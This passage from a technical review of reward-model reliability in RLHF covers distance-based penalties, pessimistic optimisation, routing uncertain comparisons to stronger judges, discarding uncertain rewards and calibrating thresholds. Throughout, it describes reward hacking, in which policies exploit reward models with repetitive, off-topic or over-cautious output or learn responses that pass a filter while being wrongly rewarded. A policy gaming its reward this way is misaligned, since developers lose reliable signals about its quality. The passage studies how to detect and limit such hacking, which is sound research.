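| Penalty on each response's distance | Variance penalty, three 3B models | 39.5% to 31.0% | 64% to 26% |
| AdvPO | Ordinary PPO | 31.0% to 20.0% | 75% to 18% |
| AdvPO | PPO with reference responses | 35.5% to 25.0% | 55% to 39% |
| AdvPO | AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |
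| AdvPO | Variance penalty, three 7B models | 29.3% to 21.9% | 60% to 33% |

Every comparison favours the distance penalty, but some margins are small. The 33.5% to 27.0% result comes from 67 wins and 54 losses, and two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference responses, the ones people preferred in the original data. When ordinary PPO also had them, AdvPO's lead fell from 57 percentage points to 16. For PPO, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, while for AdvPO they also avoided checkpoints where uncertainty kept rising. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing a better checkpoint rather than from the penalty.

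### A reward model with compressed features

Miao and colleagues changed the reward model to make distance more informative. Their model, InfoRM, has an information bottleneck, a layer that keeps only the information needed to predict preferences. For each text, the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each of 128 or 256 features. It samples each feature from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, and a second, small network computes the reward from the sampled features.

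Training maximises the usual log probability of the observed preferences minus a cost for the information in the features. For one feature, the cost is

β × ½(m² + s² − ln s² − 1),

where β sets the amount of compression. If m is 0 and s is 1 for every text, the feature is random noise and the cost is zero. If m is 2 and s is 0.5, the feature carries information about the text and the cost is 2.3β. Training keeps a feature informative only if the better predictions outweigh this cost.

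Compression makes the Mahalanobis distance easier to compute, because estimating a covariance matrix takes far fewer examples for 128 features than for 4,096. The compression penalty also pulls the features towards a Gaussian with a mean of zero. But compression may worsen the problem described earlier, in which features lose the differences that would reveal a new kind of failure.

During reinforcement learning, the researchers subtract γD from the reward, where D is a response's Mahalanobis distance from the responses of the supervised fine-tuned model, the policy's starting point. For Llama2-7B, γ = 0.1 worked best in their tests. With 128 Gaussian features, D is about 11.3 for a typical response and about 13.0 for one at the 99% cut-off. At γ = 0.1, the response at the cut-off loses only 0.17 more reward than the typical one, so the penalty mainly affects responses far beyond the cut-off.

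### Can distance identify the hacked responses?

The researchers trained policies from four base models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and gave them prompts from 15 datasets. They then measured how far the responses lay from the starting policy's responses. They had no gold reward, so they asked GPT-4 to label which responses were hacked. For every combination of model and dataset, the hacked responses tended to lie much farther away than the normal ones.

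They also tracked the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, the share of responses the test flags. It was low early in training and rose sharply later, when outliers appeared in the plots. In one test with Llama2-7B, they used it to decide when to stop training a policy against an ordinary reward model. The policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty, on both datasets they report.

Accounting for the covariance of the features, as the Mahalanobis distance does, was important. On Llama2-7B's responses to AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from the others. With Euclidean distance, the two groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly every response. This comparison covers only one model and one dataset.

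The labels limit what these results can show. Miao and colleagues told GPT-4 to mark a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. They did not give GPT-4 the reward, so it would label a repetitive response as hacked even if the reward model had scored it low. The instructions also leave out subtler failures, such as flattery or a fluent answer with false facts, and a distance that detects repetitive text might miss these.

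The 60 combinations of models and datasets are also not 60 independent tests, because the reward models for the main experiments all learned from the same two sets of human preferences, which Anthropic collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. The 15 datasets supplied different prompts, so the result is good evidence that the pattern holds across prompts, but weaker evidence that it would hold for reward models trained on other data.

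Distance from the starting policy's responses can stand in for distance from the reward model's training data only if the two sets of responses are similar. They may not be here, because the researchers fine-tuned the starting policies on conversations that users had shared online, while the responses in Anthropic's preference data came from other language models. A policy might learn to write more like the preferred responses in that data, which would bring it closer to the reward model's training data but farther from the starting policy's responses. Good responses can also be outliers if the starting policy rarely wrote anything as good.

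A low outlier probability is also only weak evidence that the penalty works. The penalty directly reduces the distance used to count outliers, so it should lower the count even if the policy finds another way to exploit the reward. The judgements of response quality are better evidence because they do not use the distance.

In an ordinary reward model, however, the features were more scattered and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Miao and colleagues conclude that their penalty and outlier measure apply only to InfoRM's features. They base this on two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which keep nearby points close together but can distort larger distances. The Mahalanobis distance in the original features might therefore still be useful.

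Zhang and colleagues did find a useful distance in ordinary reward models, since U(v) rose with the reward error on both their tasks. The two findings may be compatible, because a small increase in the distance of most responses can make the average distance a good warning during training, even if hacked and normal responses overlap too much to separate one by one.

### Results with and without the distance penalty

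The table compares InfoRM with the distance penalty against InfoRM without it. Anthropic-Helpful and AlpacaFarm mostly contain ordinary requests, while Anthropic-Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF test safety. Each cell gives the share of GPT-4's verdicts that favoured the policy with the penalty, then the share that favoured the one without it.

| Base model | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
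|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2% to 24.2% | 28.6% to 27.6% | 39.2% to 16.3% | 41.3% to 18.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8% to 20.8% | 25.7% to 21.8% | 43.6% to 17.9% | 42.2% to 17.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5% to 19.4% | 30.7% to 23.5% | 42.0% to 20.3% | 45.4% to 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% to 28.1% | 34.2% to 21.0% | 34.8% to 19.6% | 36.4% to 18.2% |

The penalty often made little difference on ordinary requests. With Llama2-7B on Anthropic-Helpful, 47.6% of the comparisons were ties, and the penalty led by only four percentage points. On the safety prompts, it led by 15 to 26 points. Miao and colleagues explain that InfoRM had already removed the visible reward hacking on ordinary requests but not on safety prompts. A further experiment supports this explanation. When they trained with twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, which lowers the risk of hacking, the penalty's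 lead on Anthropic-Harmless fell to about nine points.

Most of the improvement on ordinary requests came from the new reward model, InfoRM. With Llama2-7B on Anthropic-Helpful, InfoRM without the penalty won 58.5% of comparisons against an ordinary reward model and lost 13.9%. Adding the penalty changed these figures only slightly, to 59.8% and 10.9%.

When both policies used InfoRM, the distance penalty won 51% to 62% of comparisons with a KL penalty on Anthropic-Helpful and lost 13% to 17%, depending on the base model. On Anthropic-Harmless, it led by only four to six percentage points. The KL penalty therefore limited hacking almost as well on the safety prompts, but it seems to have held back useful changes on ordinary requests. It discourages changes in the probabilities of the words themselves, whereas the distance penalty allows any wording whose compressed features stay near the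 starting distribution.

### The link with pessimism

Pessimistic reinforcement learning trains a policy on the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. This guards against the reward model overrating a response, because training makes overrated responses more common, whereas underrating a response only means a missed opportunity. Worst-case optimisation and AdvPO both take this approach.

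Miao and colleagues argue that their distance penalty is equivalent to pessimism. They begin with a linear reward θᵀh, where h is a feature vector, and assume that the true weights lie within a region around the estimate θ̂. If the region contains every θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀS(θ − θ̂) ≤ B, the lowest plausible reward for one response is

θ̂ᵀh − √B √(hᵀS⁻¹h).

The subtracted term has the form of a Mahalanobis distance from zero. Turning it into the penalty used in the experiments requires several assumptions, some of which do not hold there.

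The argument requires the reward to be linear in fixed features, but InfoRM computes it with a small nonlinear network. The argument also covers only errors in the reward weights, not differences that the features don't capture.

The matrix S also has to change. For a model trained on comparisons, it depends on the differences between the features of paired responses. The researchers replace it with twice the corresponding matrix for the starting policy's responses, assuming that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from that policy. But both responses answer the same prompt, so they are not independent. In the two-dimensional example, the replacement gives the correct variance of 0.2 along (1, −1), the direction in which responses differ, but it gives 3.8 instead of 0 along (1, 1), the direction in which prompts differ. The assumption also fails because, as noted above, the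 responses in their preference data did not come from the starting policy.

The derivation also requires the features to have a mean of zero. InfoRM's training encourages this but does not guarantee it, and the researchers subtract the actual mean in the final formula. If that mean is not zero, the penalty differs from the one they derived.

The proof also equates the worst average reward with the average of the worst rewards. AdvPO uses the worst average, with one set of weights for the whole policy, whereas the proof uses the worst weights for each response separately, which is never less pessimistic. For example, if responses are 5 units from the mean in opposite directions, a common set of weights gives no penalty, but separate weights penalise every response. The distance penalty is therefore related to pessimistic reinforcement learning but more cautious, and the two are equivalent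 only in special cases.

Penalising uncertainty can make training favour a worse response. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has an estimated reward of 4 with a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 2.9 and 2, so training favours the first, although the second is better on average if the estimates are unbiased. Coste and colleagues warn that worst-case optimisation can reduce performance for this reason. The loss is worthwhile when the penalty falls mostly on overrated responses. If the reward model's worst errors are on responses with low variance and a small distance from the training data, the policy loses performance and can still exploit those errors.

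## How should the signals be used to decide when to trust a reward?

A developer has to estimate from labelled examples how likely a reward is to be wrong, because neither signal gives that probability, and then weigh the harm of a mistake against the effort of avoiding it. In the most direct test of this approach, sending a reward model's most uncertain pairs to a stronger judge improved accuracy much more than sending random pairs. This does little to catch mistakes that all the models share on inputs resembling the training data, so developers also need to check some of the rewards they accept.

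### Accept, discard or ask

A developer can accept an uncertain reward, discard it, or pay a person or a stronger model for a better judgement. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the option of discarding to a 1970 analysis by Chow, who weighed the cost of an error against the cost of giving no answer. The same reasoning covers all three choices. Let e be the probability that the reward model ranks a pair of responses wrongly, e′ the probability that the judge does, L the cost of a wrong ranking, c the cost of asking the judge and d the cost of discarding the pair. The expected costs are

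accept: eL; discard: d; ask: c + e′L.

The table uses L = 1, c = 0.05 and d = 0.30.

| Kind of pair | e | e′ | Accept | Discard | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 4% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Hard, but with a right answer | 35% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A matter of taste | 45% | 45% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Using the judge is worthwhile only for the second pair. The reward model is even less certain about the third, but the judge has no better information about it. A useful signal therefore has to identify pairs on which the judge would do better than the reward model, so the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters in practice.

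### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues tested this kind of routing with the pairwise SNGP model described earlier, whose uncertainty u is at least 1. They trained it on 6,766 comparisons, starting from a Llama model with eight billion parameters. When u was above a threshold, their system sent the comparison to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that generates lengthy reasoning before its verdict.

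Average uncertainty (u) was higher on two outside benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, than on the training and validation data. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects small errors in content and whether its scores are unaffected by style. The chart of these averages spans only 1.20 to 1.40, so the differences are small. If two responses' rewards differ by 2 before dividing by u, the model predicts a preference with 84% confidence at u = 1.2 and 81% at u = 1.4. Dividing by u never changes which response scores higher, so u improves accuracy only when it is used to choose which pairs go to the judge.

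The table gives accuracy averaged over each benchmark's categories. For each threshold, the random router sent the same number of pairs to the judge.

| Threshold | RewardBench pairs sent | Uncertain | Random | RM-Bench pairs sent | Uncertain | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
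| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| Judge only | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

At the lowest threshold, the router gained 86% of the judge's advantage on RewardBench with 42.5% of the calls, and 69% of the advantage on RM-Bench with 44.1% of the calls. The judge took longer over uncertain pairs, but on RewardBench, routing by uncertainty was still more accurate than random routing for about the same judging time. Sending the judge the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and reached 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and reached 89.1%.

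The uncertainty is only a modest detector of errors. Xu and colleagues report rank correlations between uncertainty and accuracy of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. Given the model's accuracy on each benchmark, these correlations correspond to AUROCs of roughly 69% and 64% for separating misranked pairs from correctly ranked ones.

The benefit also depended on the subject. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, the lowest threshold scored 98.3%, better than the reward model alone (95.8%) or the judge alone (95.5%). Asking the judge about every pair would therefore have overturned some correct rankings. On safety pairs, random routing beat uncertainty-based routing, 91.6% to 90.0%. The judge alone scored 91.1% and the reward model alone 89.4%, so there was little to gain from routing.

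Random routing is an easy baseline to beat. A harder one would route the pairs with the smallest predicted difference in reward, which requires no separate uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* reports that some other researchers already use this margin as their measure of uncertainty. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on u.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Xu and colleagues trained policies with four responses to each prompt and sent up to 18.3% of the comparisons to the judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the resulting policy won 29.8% of its comparisons with a fixed opponent. A policy trained with random routing won 28.5%, and one trained without the judge won 28.1%. Each figure has a confidence interval of about two percentage points either way. Uncertainty-based routing did better than random routing at all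 three thresholds they tried, but the differences were small, and it had no consistent advantage on a third benchmark.

### Discarding uncertain rewards

A developer without a better judge can discard uncertain rewards. Lou and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models and measured uncertainty as the largest gap between the models' scores for a response. On 2,000 held-out prompts, rewards with low uncertainty were more reliable than those with high uncertainty.

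In a test with simulated OOD inputs, the three models disagreed much more on multiplication questions, such as 233 × 6124, than on familiar examples. A calculator would judge answers to these questions better than any ensemble. The change of subject is also extreme, so the result is weak evidence that disagreement can identify near-OOD inputs.

The researchers also filtered data for repeated rounds of DPO. In each round, the policy wrote responses to 8,000 prompts, and the reward model chose the better and worse ones to form pairs. The researchers then kept the half of the pairs with lower uncertainty. Without the filter, the reward model did poorly and could make the policy worse. With the filter, the policy did better than one trained with a reward model that closely matched the starting policy. These runs seem to have measured uncertainty by a single reward model's predicted variance,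 which is meant to represent human disagreement. They therefore don't show that filtering by ensemble disagreement would work as well.

Filtering can also be too strict. When Lou and colleagues penalised responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold during PPO, the loosest of their three finite thresholds worked best. They explain that the stricter ones left too little useful data.

*CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that judge computer-using agents, takes a stricter approach. It combines several models and prompt templates and accepts a verdict only when they all agree. The paper argues that developers can replace discarded samples by generating more, whereas unreliable rewards directly damage training. But if the models always disagree about one kind of task, generating more samples won't help, and the policy will learn nothing about that task.

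### Guarantees and their assumptions

Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into intervals that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate. A developer compares predictions with known ratings on held-out examples, then adjusts the intervals until they contain, for example, 90% of those ratings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) applies this to a reward model that predicts several quantiles of a response's rating, and treats a reward as unreliable when its interval is wide.

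One paper tested each method on the half of the responses for which its uncertainty estimates were lowest. On UltraFeedback, the paper's own method had a mean squared error of 0.383, compared with 0.473 for an ensemble. A model without uncertainty estimates had an error of 1.481 on a random half. Each method also made its own reward predictions, so some of the difference may come from more accurate predictions rather than from better selection of which ones to trust.

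The basic guarantee applies only on average. Intervals that contain 95% of the ratings for nine-tenths of the inputs and 45% for the rest still contain 90% overall. The guarantee also requires the held-out examples and the new inputs to be exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same distribution. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption by changing the responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shift during training may make their method less reliable, and they leave most tests during reinforcement learning to future work. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) also assumes exchangeability in deriving lower bounds for models that score individual steps of reasoning.

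Even correct intervals can become too wide to use. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) argues that a system then needs a reliable way to abstain. The relevant measure in that case is the error rate among the outputs the system accepts, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls the selective risk. Accepting fewer outputs can lower this risk.

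*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for choosing the threshold for accepting answers to questions, using any uncertainty score. For each possible threshold, the method measures the error rate among accepted answers in a labelled calibration set and computes an upper confidence bound. It then picks the loosest threshold whose bound is below the target error rate.

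Suppose the target is for the reward model to misrank at most 10% of the pairs a threshold accepts. If the threshold accepts 500 labelled pairs and the model misranks 35, the error rate is 7% and the 95% upper bound is about 9.2%, so the threshold passes. If it accepts only 100 pairs and the model misranks seven, the error rate is still 7%, but the upper bound is nearly 13%, so the threshold fails.

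*Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a series of language-model judges, starting with a cheap one, and passes a case to a stronger judge only when the current judge's confidence falls below a calibrated threshold. Unlike Xu and colleagues' thresholds, these guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. This guarantee, too, depends on calibration data that resemble the cases the system will face.

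### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

If unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms. LeVine and colleagues' energy score had an FPR@95 of 60.2% when they translated both the prompts and the responses. They don't define FPR@95, but they adapted the score from work on classifiers, where the term usually has the meaning given earlier. With that definition, 10,000 pairs of which 500 are OOD would give these results:

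| Pairs | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| OOD | 199 | 301 | 500 |
| All | 674 | 9,326 | 10,000 |

Only about 30% of the flags are correct, and the detector accepts 301 of the 500 OOD pairs. The OOD share falls from 5% of all pairs to 3.2% of the accepted ones. If half the pairs were OOD, about 89% of the detector's flags would be correct at the same threshold.

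The flags are even less useful for finding wrong rewards. As noted earlier, the reward model correctly ranks 72.3% of English pairs and 64.4% of fully translated ones. If flags are unrelated to errors within each group, it misranks 30% of the flagged pairs and 28% of the accepted ones. Discarding every flagged pair would remove about 202 wrong rankings and 472 correct ones, raising accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. Even a perfect detector of translated pairs would raise it by only 0.4 points.

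### Combining distance and variance

A developer who measures both signals can sort inputs into four groups. The developer should use the variance of the score differences between responses to the same prompt, because taking differences removes the arbitrary offsets.

| Distance | Variance | Likely cause | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | High | A gap in the training data | Ask a judge or discard the reward, and label some examples for retraining |
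| Large | Low | A harmless change, or the same wrong extrapolation by every model | Label a sample of this kind of input before accepting the rewards |
| Small | High | Noisy labels, or a distinction that only some models learned | Ask a judge if there is a right answer, otherwise treat the responses as tied |
| Small | Low | Plentiful data, or a mistake that every model shares | Accept the reward, but check a random sample |

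When both signals are high, a developer can discard a repetitive or off-topic response without asking a judge. Miao and colleagues found that many distant responses were of this kind. But a sensible answer to a new kind of request is worth labelling, because the reward model could learn from it.

A large distance with low variance is harder to interpret, because the ensemble's members may agree on a reward that is right or wrong. The reward model that LeVine and colleagues tested did almost as well when they translated only the posts, so discarding every such pair would lose useful rewards. But every member of an ensemble can also wrongly favour a summary far longer than any in the training data. Labelling a hundred or so of the new inputs can show whether the rewards are accurate. If the error rate is normal, the developer can add such inputs to the data used to fit the distance, as Feng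 and colleagues did with Swahili conversations.

High variance is common near the training data, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with ordinary summaries. A judge can help if one summary contains a factual error that some of the models missed, but it will add little if several people also disagree about which summary is better.

The most difficult case is an input that is close to the training data and on which all the models agree on a wrong reward, such as the wrong solution with a boxed answer described earlier. No threshold on distance or variance will catch it without also rejecting many good answers. The same problem occurs outside language. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) warns that an incorrect simulation can stay close to the training data, so a small Mahalanobis distance cannot rule out a large error.

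Catching such mistakes requires information from outside the ensemble. A developer can run a program, check a calculation, or ask a judge with different training. They can also make a change that shouldn't affect the reward, such as removing the box, and see whether the score falls. A language-model judge may have the same bias as the reward models, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a direct check of the answer.

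### Checking the thresholds locally

A threshold that works on one dataset can behave very differently on another. With a threshold of 1.30, Xu and colleagues sent 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to the judge but only 9.0% of the pairs in their reinforcement learning run. Developers therefore need labelled examples from their own prompts and policy to set the threshold.

They can sort these examples into bands by distance or variance and measure the error rates of the reward model and the judge in each band. With the costs used earlier, asking the judge is worthwhile in a band where the reward model is wrong 20% of the time and the judge 12%, because the call costs 0.05 and saves 0.08 on average. If the error rates are 10% and 8%, the call saves only 0.02, which is less than it costs.

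Developers should also measure errors separately at different reward levels, because training and best-of-n sampling favour the highest-scoring responses. If the reward model greatly overrates 40% of the top 1% of responses and none of the others, the overall error rate is 0.4%, but a system that always picks from that top 1% would choose an overrated response 40% of the time.

The labelled sample must include accepted inputs as well as flagged ones. In the example of 10,000 pairs, labelling all 674 flagged pairs would reveal the 475 false alarms but none of the 301 OOD pairs that passed. A random sample of 300 accepted pairs would contain about ten of those missed OOD pairs. If a developer checks a random sample of 300 accepted rewards and finds no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such errors is about 1%. Because people often disagree about preferences, each pair needs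 several labels or an answer that someone can verify.

Developers need to repeat these checks as the policy changes. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to limit the number of judge calls, but this can hide a growing problem. Suppose a fixed threshold flags 9% of pairs at first and 30% later. Raising it to flag only 9% again would keep the share of pairs sent to the judge steady, but the system would then accept the other 21% without checking them. It is safer to keep recording how many pairs the original threshold flags, and to raise the threshold only if new labels show that the reward model is reliable on the pairs that would no longer be flagged.

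Retraining the reward model changes its features and scores, so developers must recompute the mean, the covariance and every threshold. Even if the reward model stays the same, a policy trained only on accepted rewards can learn to produce responses whose rewards are wrong but pass the filter. The error rate among accepted rewards can therefore rise while the number of flags stays constant. Developers can detect this rise only by collecting new labels on accepted responses.
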